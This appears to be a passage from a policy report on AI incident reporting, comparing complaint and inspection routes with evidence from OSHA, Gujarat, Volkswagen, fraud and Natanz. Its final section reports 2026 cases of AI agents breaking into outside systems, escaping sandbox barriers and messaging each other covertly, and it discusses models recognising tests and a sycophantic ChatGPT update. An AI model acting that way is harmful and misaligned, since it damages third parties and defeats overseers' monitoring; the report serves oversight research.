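The European definition is broader than California's in that it includes breaches of fundamental-rights law. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics fault California's concept of catastrophic risk for leaving out disinformation, environmental damage and the perpetuation of sexism and racism. If a model discriminated against thousands of job applicants, this could therefore count as a serious incident under the European definition, but California's reporting system would not record it.

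The public may not learn much from California's reports either. The Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents to the Legislature and the governor, but must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the statutory text on CounselStack.

### Compulsory reports for severe events, voluntary ones for the rest

Gailmard and colleagues recommend that developers at first be required to report only a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Users, businesses that build on the models and others could report anything else voluntarily. If the duty were broader, they argue, minor reports would overwhelm the authority, and developers might comply only superficially. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel programme likewise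 began with narrow criteria and expanded as its capacity grew.

The list has to be precise as well as short. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over. One manufacturer denied that a problem was related to safety and later recalled cars because of it. Some states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, so companies did not disclose these thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, perhaps because companies that had to disclose breaches took more care to prevent them.

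A short list of severe events will miss most of what an authority could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Near misses often have the same causes as accidents, which is the best argument for including voluntary reporting in the design. Gailmard and colleagues also concede that a focus on severe events could draw scarce resources away from existing harms, such as bias, and towards more speculative ones.

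It isn't clear who would send the voluntary reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework from OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. It did find that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Little is known about how they use this agreement. It makes sense for hazards that several developers share, but the information goes to competitors rather than to a regulator.

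Consumers mostly complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If people treat chatbots the same way, the companies that run them will receive most of the complaints. An authority would then see more complaints by requiring companies to pass them on than by advertising its own complaint form.

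### Why a developer would report itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a regulator can make confession worthwhile without weakening deterrence by charging those who confess slightly less than the average penalty they would face if they kept quiet.

Suppose a regulator catches 20% of violations and fines each violator it catches $5 million. A developer that has broken the rule and says nothing faces an expected penalty of $1 million. If the regulator fines those who confess $990,000, confessing is slightly cheaper. A developer deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay almost as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes.

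The regulator no longer has to find the violators who confess. If there are 100 violations a year and each investigation costs $300,000, catching 20 of them costs at least $6 million, and the regulator can save most of this. It still has to keep enough investigators to make a 20% chance of being caught believable, or companies will stop confessing. Companies that dislike risk benefit too, because they trade a possible $5 million fine for a smaller, certain one.

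The discount can't make up for weak detection. If the developer thinks there is only a 2% chance that anyone will link the harm to it, it expects to pay $100,000 on average if it stays silent, so it won't pay $990,000 to confess. The regulator could lower the charge for confessing to $99,000 and hear about more violations, but a developer considering a violation would then expect to pay only about $100,000, a tenth of what it expected before. Developers therefore have the least reason to report harm when nobody else can trace it, which is when their reports would be most valuable.

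A developer also can't confess to a violation it hasn't noticed. In the example, noticing a violation saves it only $10,000, the difference between the expected penalty and the charge for confessing. If monitoring costs more than that for each violation it uncovers, the fines give the developer no reason to monitor. It may monitor anyway to protect its own systems and customers, but a regulator that wants to be sure has to require it.

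SB 53 changes the calculation because it penalises the failure to report rather than the incident. An incident need not involve any violation, so reporting it may bring no fine, while failing to report it risks a fine of up to $1 million. With the chances of a penalty from the earlier worked example, the average fine for not reporting a visible harm is $300,000 if the harm is easy to trace, but only $100,000 if it is hard to trace. A report takes staff time, and it may start an investigation that uncovers a breach of the company's safety framework or give a victim's lawyers a document to request. For a large developer, the resulting costs could easily exceed $100,000, although directors may want to obey the law regardless.

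A safe harbour can make reporting less risky for companies. In the version Gailmard and colleagues describe, a company that reports promptly and openly avoids punitive enforcement unless it was wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not promise lighter treatment to developers that report. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. They also warn that companies may keep fewer records if they expect those records to be used in court.

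The objection to safe harbours follows from Kaplow and Shavell's argument. If confession costs nothing, a developer can break a rule, report itself and keep the profit. Excluding wilful misconduct removes the worst cases, but a regulator may struggle to prove what was wilful. The objection is much weaker for near misses. Hardly anyone outside the company would have found out about them, so forgiving them gives up little deterrence and may bring in a lot of information. (Competition authorities often reserve full immunity for the first company to confess, which makes members of a cartel race each other.)

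### How weak reports add up to a signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Users posted examples in which it encouraged them to stop taking medicines or endorsed conspiracy theories. By 29 April, about a week later, OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Any one of these conversations could have been a fluke, but so many people posted similar ones that the problem was hard to dismiss.

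Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that OpenAI was lucky the failure made for entertaining posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT and had lasted for weeks, but no comparable correction followed. Those cases were harder to fix than a bad update. Dai and colleagues suspect that the way the two websites present complaints also mattered, because likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people had the same problem, while Reddit threads read as individual stories.

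They propose doing this counting deliberately. People who use a particular AI system, or whom it affects, report experiences they think were harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they match a pattern that calls for action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator. The developer knows most about the system and can repair it, but it can also hide the results. An outside body knows little beyond what the reports contain and has to rely on legal or public pressure.

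The US consumer finance regulator's complaint process centres on resolving individual complaints rather than counting them to find patterns. The regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics later found troubling patterns in the complaint database. The American vaccine reporting system, VAERS, is used to look for patterns. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the raised risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that separating the reports by demographic group from the start would have revealed this sooner.

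A small calculation shows how a handful of reports can be informative. Suppose an authority normally receives two reports a month that a certain medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. This month it receives seven. If the reports are independent of one another and the underlying rate hasn't changed, their number should follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of receiving k reports when λ are expected is

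P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 2, the chance of seven or more reports is about 0.0045, or one in 220. The seven reports together are therefore a good reason for the authority to investigate, even though no single report proves anything.

That conclusion depends on the figure of two expected reports, which depends on how many people use the chatbot. If the number of users tripled during the month, the authority should have expected six reports, and the chance of seven or more is then 39%. Gailmard and colleagues count missing usage figures among the main unsolved problems of AI incident reporting. The developer usually has these figures, but SB 53 doesn't require it to include them in its transparency reports, which must state such things as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

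Repeated testing increases the chance of false alarms. An authority that checks one chatbot every month for a year has a 5% chance of seeing at least one month this unusual even if nothing is wrong. If it watches 500 combinations of product and harm, it should expect two or three false alarms every month. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 500 below 5% in a given month, it would have to wait for ten reports instead of seven, and would miss some real problems. For continuously arriving data, Dai and colleagues recommend sequential tests, which let an analyst check the evidence repeatedly without raising the overall rate of false alarms. They note that extending these tests to many hypotheses at once is still an open problem.

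Attribution matters here as well, because adding up complaints works much less well when a harm is visible but nobody can tell which model caused it. Suppose five developers' models each normally produce two reports a month, and one of them suddenly produces seven. If people can say which model they used, the chance of at least seven reports about that model in a normal month is 0.0045, as before. If they can't, the authority sees 15 reports where it expected ten. The chance of at least 15 in a normal month is 0.08, so the increase is much harder to distinguish from normal variation.

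The reports may also not be independent of each other. A newspaper story can prompt 50 people to report in one afternoon, and a rival or an angry online community can flood the system with false complaints. An authority can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of reports or asking for transcripts, though a determined person can fake transcripts.

### The reports that nobody sends

Drug safety has the best evidence on how often incidents go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared spontaneous reports with other evidence of how often reactions had occurred. The median under-reporting rate was 94% overall and 85% in studies of specific serious reactions.

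An AI reporting system could do worse than one that relies on doctors, who have medical training and a patient to examine. Someone who takes slightly bad advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad. Reporting can work much better for severe, obvious events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation authority hears about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. These collisions may leave visible damage, professionals know how to report them, and more than ten sources supply information about them.

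Under-reporting affects estimates of how common a problem is more than it affects the search for a sudden change. If people report 6% of cases, two reports in one month suggest about 33 cases, and seven in another suggest about 117. The ratio between the two months is still correct if the reporting rate stays the same. But if publicity raises the rate to 12%, the authority should expect four reports instead of two from the same number of cases, and the chance of seven or more rises to 11%.

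Some groups also report much less than others. A model that gives worse answers in one language may harm people who don't know the complaint form exists, or who can't read it. An authority can try to estimate this underreporting with a survey or by examining a random sample of cases itself. Without such a check, an absence of reports is weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Watchdogs and the press

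Outsiders can also report a violation that hasn't hurt anyone. The Midas Project, for example, complained that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards, which OpenAI disputes. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but a missing safeguard isn't an incident, so a watchdog has to take such a complaint to the attorney general or the press. It can easily name the company, though, because it is comparing that company's own documents.

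Some watchdogs collect evidence directly from the public. Dai and colleagues describe a Mozilla project in which volunteers installed a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. Projects like this often depend on grants, and several have closed.

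Companies sometimes change their behaviour after bad publicity. Apple, for example, apologised and changed its practices after the Guardian revealed that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, where they use a mathematical model to study when press coverage alone could keep developers acting safely.

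In the model, each developer chooses whether to make a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two news outlets. One outlet investigates developers and judges them correctly with probability q, but costs its readers something. The other is free and guesses. Developers and users gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

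If all users follow the careful outlet, safety pays when

(2q − 1) × b > c

where b is what a developer gains when a user adopts its product and c is the extra cost of making it safe. With two of the values that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues use, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, an outlet that is right 90% of the time makes safety worthwhile, because 0.32 is more than 0.2. An outlet that is right 70% of the time does not, because the left side falls to 0.16.

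Good journalism can also shrink its own audience. When most products are safe, people stop paying for careful reporting and adopt everything, so unsafe developers return until careful reporting is worth paying for again. In one example in the paper, following the careful outlet stops being worthwhile once about 88% of developers are safe. If half of the developers in that example start out making safe products, these cycles continue indefinitely, but if only 45% do, the population ends up with unsafe products that nobody adopts. In a broader set of runs, 38.6% of the starting points led to that second outcome.

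The model is very simple and leaves out the biases of real outlets. It also covers only harm to the people who choose the product. A company that someone else's AI agent has broken into has no subscription to cancel, so it can't punish the developer that way. When reporters can't tell which developer was responsible, q falls towards 0.5, the accuracy of a guess. The left side of the inequality then falls to zero, so press coverage gives developers no reason to pay for safety, however many stories appear.

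## Which route finds more in industries that have tried both?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, inspects both employers that someone has complained about and employers it has picked itself. Its records therefore allow an unusually direct comparison of reports and inspections, and the two kinds of visit find nearly the same number of serious violations per visit. In most other industries, researchers have studied only one route at a time. Their results suggest that inspections can reduce harm, that employees and journalists expose much of what official overseers miss, and that companies learn to pass tests they can predict.

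### Complaint visits and planned visits

GAO's *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies*, which the audit agency of the US Congress published in 2004, compares the results of visits in fiscal years 2000 and 2001. (The figures for hours also include 2002.)

| | Visits after a complaint | Planned visits |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces visited | 17,478 | 41,932 |
| Share with a serious violation | 50% | 46% |
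| Average hours per visit | 29.7 | 18.1 |
| Workplaces with a serious violation per 100 hours | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Complaint visits found a serious violation slightly more often than planned visits, but planned visits found about 50% more serious violations per hour of work. Complaint visits took longer partly because they more often involved health hazards, which required inspectors to take and test samples.

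OSHA made the complaint visits in the table when someone alleged a serious hazard. It handled other complaints by phone or fax, which took 1.4 hours on average. It made planned visits to workplaces with high injury rates. The table therefore compares complaints and workplaces that OSHA had already selected as likely to involve hazards, and a visit prompted by a typical complaint or made to a random workplace might find much less.

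Inspectors also found different hazards on the two kinds of visit. On planned visits, they most often cited the rules on scaffolds and fall protection, but these ranked only 18th and 25th on complaint visits. Perhaps workers on building sites take the risk of falling for granted, or perhaps the visits went to different trades. Either way, an agency that relied on complaints would have seen much less of a hazard that can easily kill someone.

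In September 1974, OSHA received a complaint about kepone, a toxic substance, at a pesticide plant. It did not investigate until August 1975, after a state official had described serious illnesses among the employees. Following the scandal, OSHA began visiting workplaces after virtually every complaint, which left some of its offices almost no time for planned visits.

GAO examined 359 complaint files in 1979 and found that 80% of the matters people had complained about broke no OSHA standard. Only 40 of the 1,122 allegations led to a citation for a serious violation. But inspectors who visited the workplaces to investigate also found 142 serious violations unrelated to the complaints. Complaints were thus useful partly because they brought inspectors to the workplace, whether or not the complaints were right. A regulator that only writes to the company about the allegation would miss these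 other violations.

GAO concluded that OSHA was spending too much time on complaints, but the economist Robert Smith disagreed. In *Greasing the Squeaky Wheel* (1986), he found that complaint visits and scheduled visits in 1977–79 were similarly productive at uncovering safety violations. He also found that changes OSHA made in 1980 in response to GAO did not improve the yield of complaint visits relative to scheduled ones. The two results are compatible because GAO examined whether the complaints were right and Smith examined what inspectors found on their visits.

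How much complaints uncover also depends on how the agency handles them. An audit for the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2023) reviewed 100 complaints and referrals from fiscal years 2019 and 2020 and concluded that OSHA did not consistently address them adequately.

### Violations that workers keep to themselves

OSHA's figures don't cover workplaces that nobody complained about and no inspector visited, so researchers have to ask workers directly to find out how many violations go unreported. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed workers in US shops and restaurants about breaches of labour standards, such as unpaid overtime, and found that 38% had experienced one. Only 26.5% of those workers complained to anyone, mostly to management, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency, which is about five of every 1,000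 workers surveyed.

One report may be enough to expose a violation that affects many people. If 100 workers in a warehouse are underpaid and each independently has a 1.4% chance of telling an agency, the chance that at least one does is 76%. If only five people know about a violation, the chance is 7%. AI engineers may be more or less willing to report than warehouse workers, but few of them may know about any one violation. They are also usually witnesses rather than victims, so they have no unpaid wages to recover by reporting.

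Weil and colleagues attribute workers' silence to fear of retaliation. They found that union membership was associated with an eightfold increase in complaints to the government, which is discouraging for AI, an industry with almost no unions. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024) reports that more than 22% of American workers say they would not report unsafe conditions because they fear retaliation. It describes a proposal by the legal scholar Daiquiri Steele to rely on regular checks instead of complaints.

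Complaints can also send inspectors to the wrong places. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* finds that compliance explains only a small part of the differences in complaint rates between industries. GAO's 2004 report was more positive, finding that industries with more injuries also tended to have more complaint visits. Air transport was one exception, with the highest injury rate in 2001 but a lower rate of complaint visits than almost all the other most dangerous industries.

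### Whether inspections reduce injuries

A regulator cares more about preventing harm than about finding violations. To measure prevention, researchers need to compare inspected employers with similar ones that were not inspected. This is difficult when inspectors go where something has already gone wrong, because injuries at those workplaces might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad year.

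California's safety regulator chose some employers in high-injury industries for inspection at random, which let researchers measure the effect of inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 2% to 16%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 40%). These intervals are converted from the published ones, which appear to be in logarithms. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

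The study is not quite a randomised trial. According to the Department of Labor's review of the evidence, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they built a comparison group by matching employers on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip employers on the list. The reviewers rated the causal evidence as moderate, though they were satisfied that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

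The estimate may also understate what an inspection programme achieves, because it measures only the effect of an actual visit and leaves out the effect of the threat of one. Employers in both groups knew that an inspector might come, so both may have been more careful than they would have been without inspections.

Other studies mostly agree that inspections help but disagree on how much. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined results from Europe and North America and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury. The confidence interval runs from 3% to 43%, and the individual studies differ greatly.

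Penalties may explain some of the variation. Among Pennsylvania manufacturers, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, found that visits ending in a penalty reduced injuries by 19–24% a year for two years, while visits without one had no such effect. The fine itself may not have caused the reduction, since inspectors impose fines where they find something wrong, and those employers have the most to improve. The effect of penalties has also changed over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2004), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimated that inspections with penalties cut injuries by about 15% in the earliest years they studied, starting in 1979, but by a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They could not explain the decline.

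### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

Two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat tested changes to who examines polluting factories and how often. Factories there normally hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

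Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the new rules changed how auditors were paid and added checks on their work at the same time, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

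*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) examined official inspections at 960 plants. The researchers doubled the rate of inspection for half of the plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. A 2014 version of the study reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to receive a citation, so the programme would have looked successful if judged by citations. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the limit.

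The regulator chose which plants to inspect better than random selection would have. Half of the plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator knew rather little about how much each plant polluted, so its targeting could still have been better.

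These results seem to conflict with California's, where random visits did reduce injuries. The Gujarat experiment added random visits where inspectors were already visiting the worst plants often. In California, researchers compared visited and unvisited employers in high-injury industries. Random visits presumably help more where inspectors have already visited fewer of the worst offenders.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

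Corporate fraud is like a false safety statement in that few people outside the company know the truth. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifies who exposed each one.

In the 2007 working paper, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 19% of the fraud cases, industry regulators with 16%, the press and auditors with 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with only 6%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud exposed 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened auditing and accounting rules, and slightly over half afterwards.

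These figures are good evidence that no single route is enough, but they don't divide neatly into inspections and reports. An industry regulator may discover a fraud during a routine inspection or after a tip, and an auditor works for the company but has a duty to find errors. Dyck and colleagues also found that financial rewards for exposing fraud against the government increased detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits, which somewhat eases the worry that paying AI informants would attract false reports.

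### Tests that companies can see coming

Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors operate only one day in six, on a public schedule. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air was significantly worse on days without monitoring. The difference came from short-term reductions on the monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaching the standard.

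Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the areas with the largest gaps tended to have many wood product manufacturers and mines.

The people who run pollution monitors can switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

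Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when the car was undergoing an official laboratory emissions test. The emissions controls worked fully during the test but not on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Regulators had inspected these models before allowing them onto the market, but the company knew exactly what the test would involve.

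Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions in 2014. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned them to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving, and they tested three cars with portable instruments. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the US limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit, although both cars had passed in the laboratory. The researchers had not set out to catch Volkswagen and did not know why the readings were so high.

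Regulators took more than a year to find the explanation for the measurement. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical problems and offered a recall. When new tests showed that the recall had barely helped, the regulators refused to approve the next year's diesel models without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

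The researchers could discover this because the cars were on the road and a portable instrument could measure their emissions. They also knew who had made each car they tested, so they could easily attribute the emissions. Someone measuring dirty air over a motorway would have known that something was wrong, but not which manufacturer was to blame.

### A hidden nuclear site

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility near Natanz. It turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been visiting Iran's declared nuclear sites for decades, but they did not visit Natanz until February 2003.

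The IAEA's routine inspections were designed to check that nuclear material at declared sites stayed where it should, and were much less suited to finding undeclared ones. Iran could also argue that building Natanz in secret had not yet broken a rule, because its agreement at the time did not require it to declare a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In this report's terms, the half-built plant was arguably a dangerous condition rather than a violation.

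The opposition group wanted to bring down the Iranian government, so it had a motive to exaggerate. But its motives mattered less because inspectors could check whether the plant at Natanz existed. The group's sources remain disputed, and US intelligence reportedly already knew about the site. The case therefore shows that outside information can direct inspectors to a hidden site, but not that such information usually comes from insiders acting on conscience.

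The announcement made the inspections possible, but it did not by itself establish what Iran had done. During 2003, IAEA inspectors took samples, visited other sites and compared Iran's explanations. They established that Iran had failed to declare imports and processing of nuclear material, and Iran admitted that it had secretly tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with nuclear material.

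### Why counts of detected cases can't rank the routes

Of the frauds that came to light, employees exposed 19% and the SEC exposed 6%. This does not show that employees are three times as good at detecting fraud, because the figures leave out any kind of fraud that nobody notices. The shares also depend on who exposes a fraud first. If an employee exposes a fraud in March that an inspector would have found in June, the case counts only toward the employees' share.

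Deterrence further distorts the comparison, because inspections that prevent violations leave fewer to find. Suppose companies commit 100 violations a year when there are no inspections, and employees report 20 of them. The regulator then hires inspectors who detect half of all violations, and the risk of being caught deters 80 of the 100. Inspectors find 10 of the remaining 20. Judged by detections, inspectors would seem half as useful as employees were, even though violations fell by 80%.

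Fear of being reported can also deter violations, so a low count of reports may be just as misleading. The 142 unrelated violations in GAO's files are hard to classify. Inspectors found them but would not have been there without a complaint, so they could be counted under either inspections or reports.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing cases by checking a sample independently, as Duflo and colleagues did with repeat measurements and Weil and colleagues did with a survey. A different method uses the overlap between the two routes. Suppose inspectors find 30 violations in a year, employees report 20, and six are on both lists. Employees reported six of the inspectors' 30 cases, or 20%. If they report the same share of all violations, their 20 reports imply a total of about

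20 / 0.20 = 100 violations

The two routes together found 44 of the 100 cases, so 56 went undetected. Inspectors were better at detecting cases than employees, who found 20 of the 100, or 20%. Inspectors found six of those 20, or 30%.

This method works only if being on one list does not make a violation more likely to be on the other. Conspicuous violations are likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The method also misses violations that neither route could find.

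### How much applies to a handful of AI companies

Workplaces and factories number in the thousands and break rules often, but very few companies train frontier AI models. Suppose there are five, each with a 4% chance of committing a severe violation in a given year. Even a regulator that detected every severe violation would find none in 82% of years. If inspections halved the risk, the average would fall from two severe violations per decade to one, and nobody could distinguish that improvement from luck.

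An AI regulator therefore can't repeat the California study with severe violations. It could count more frequent failures, such as late incident reports, but better paperwork doesn't necessarily make a company less likely to cause a catastrophe. For the same reason, the 9.4% reduction in injuries is a poor guide to how much inspections would reduce rare disasters. It is mainly some evidence that inspections change what companies do.

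The findings about incentives carry over better to AI, because they don't depend on how many companies there are, and AI developers also choose and pay some of their evaluators. The repeat measurements in Gujarat would be harder to copy. A second technician there could compare a reading with a numerical limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an AI agent is adequately contained.

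Predictable tests could be an even greater problem for AI than for diesel engines. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a test, while an AI model might learn to recognise one without anyone at the company intending it. Surprise visits to the company would not solve this if the model can still tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluators would also need to examine what the model did in real work, which is roughly what the West Virginia researchers did with cars.

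The lesson from Gujarat about choosing which factories to inspect matters less when a regulator can visit every AI developer. But the regulator still has to choose which training runs, models and records to examine, and it may know even less about those than the Gujarat regulator knew about its factories.

Evidence from fraud cases is probably the best guide to detecting false safety statements, and it favours protecting employees and journalists as well as hiring inspectors. But large financial frauds are often discovered eventually because the money runs out. A false claim about a safety test may never be discovered if the danger it conceals never causes harm, so if employees stay silent, there might be nothing for anyone else to find.

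For dangerous systems used only inside a company, the Natanz case is a closer parallel than any of the large-sample studies. The IAEA faced one organisation with a strong motive for secrecy, and its inspectors mostly saw what that organisation had declared. An AI regulator whose inspectors see only the models a developer lists would be in the same position. It would not know to ask for an unlisted model's logs until someone else told it about the model.

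## Who discovered the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

Several of the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 ran on models that their developers used only internally. In the best-documented cases, the victim or the developer usually noticed first. A regulator was not the first to notice in any of the accounts discussed here.

### Dates and delays

The figures in brackets are days since the break-in began, given as a range where the accounts state only the month. Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time, which is why some accounts date that break-in to 18 June.

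| Case | Break-in began | First to notice | Developer identified | Authority told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11 July | Hugging Face, 13–15 July (2–4) | 20 July (9) | Law enforcement, by 16 July (5) | Attack: 16 July (5); OpenAI's role: 21 July (10) |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's agent) | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August (54) | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | 24 September (97) |
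| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July (85–114) | 24 July (85–114) | Anthropic's account mentions no authority | 30 July (91–120) |
| German programming website (OpenAI's agents) | May | The site's moderator, by 19 June | By OpenAI some weeks before 4 September; by outside researchers in late August | European Union, by 7 September (99–129) | 4 September (96–126) |

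Meta and Google had cases too. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Meta disclosed unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that this disclosure came days after OpenAI's. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, although bzh.life calls Google's the first known case of its kind. The table omits the Meta and Google cases because there is no firm information on who noticed them and when.

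### Hugging Face saw the attack but not the attacker

Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days because it uses language models to sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company could tell that an autonomous agent was behind them. When it reported the intrusion to law enforcement and then to the public, it didn't know which model the agent was using and couldn't name a suspect.

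On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, though it still saw no connection with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's incident report, on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

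The attribution required evidence from both companies. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name on its own, but the companies settled the matter within a day by comparing records, which depended on OpenAI getting in touch. A developer that recognised its own agents in a victim's public statement could instead have kept quiet.

It is hard to know how much Hugging Face's announcement mattered. OpenAI might have discovered the attack without help, because its alert of 19 July came from monitoring its own systems and the saved credentials would have pointed to Hugging Face anyway. But OpenAI might not have told the public a day later if Hugging Face hadn't already done so.

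### What OpenAI's staff had seen before the attack

OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent break the rules by reaching the internet and exchange messages with other agents through an internal server. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were doing the same thing, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, then restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as a failure to act on several warnings.

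OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. The team that had noticed the board was not the team with the authority to stop the tests. The two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier knew of a weakness that no outsider could see.

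An inspector could have found evidence that agents were getting past their barriers at any time in the 46 days between 26 May and the intrusion on 11 July. An inspector visiting once a quarter, on evenly spaced days unrelated to these events, would have had about a 50% chance of arriving in that period. With yearly visits, the chance would have been about 13%.

An inspector would have needed to do more than arrive in time, because OpenAI's responders looked at the evidence on 27 June and let the test continue. The inspector would probably have understood the systems less well than the responders, but would not have had a test to finish, and might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were leaving each other messages.

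OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write before they act, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. Testing the monitors on the same incident that was used to improve them will tend to overstate how well they work.

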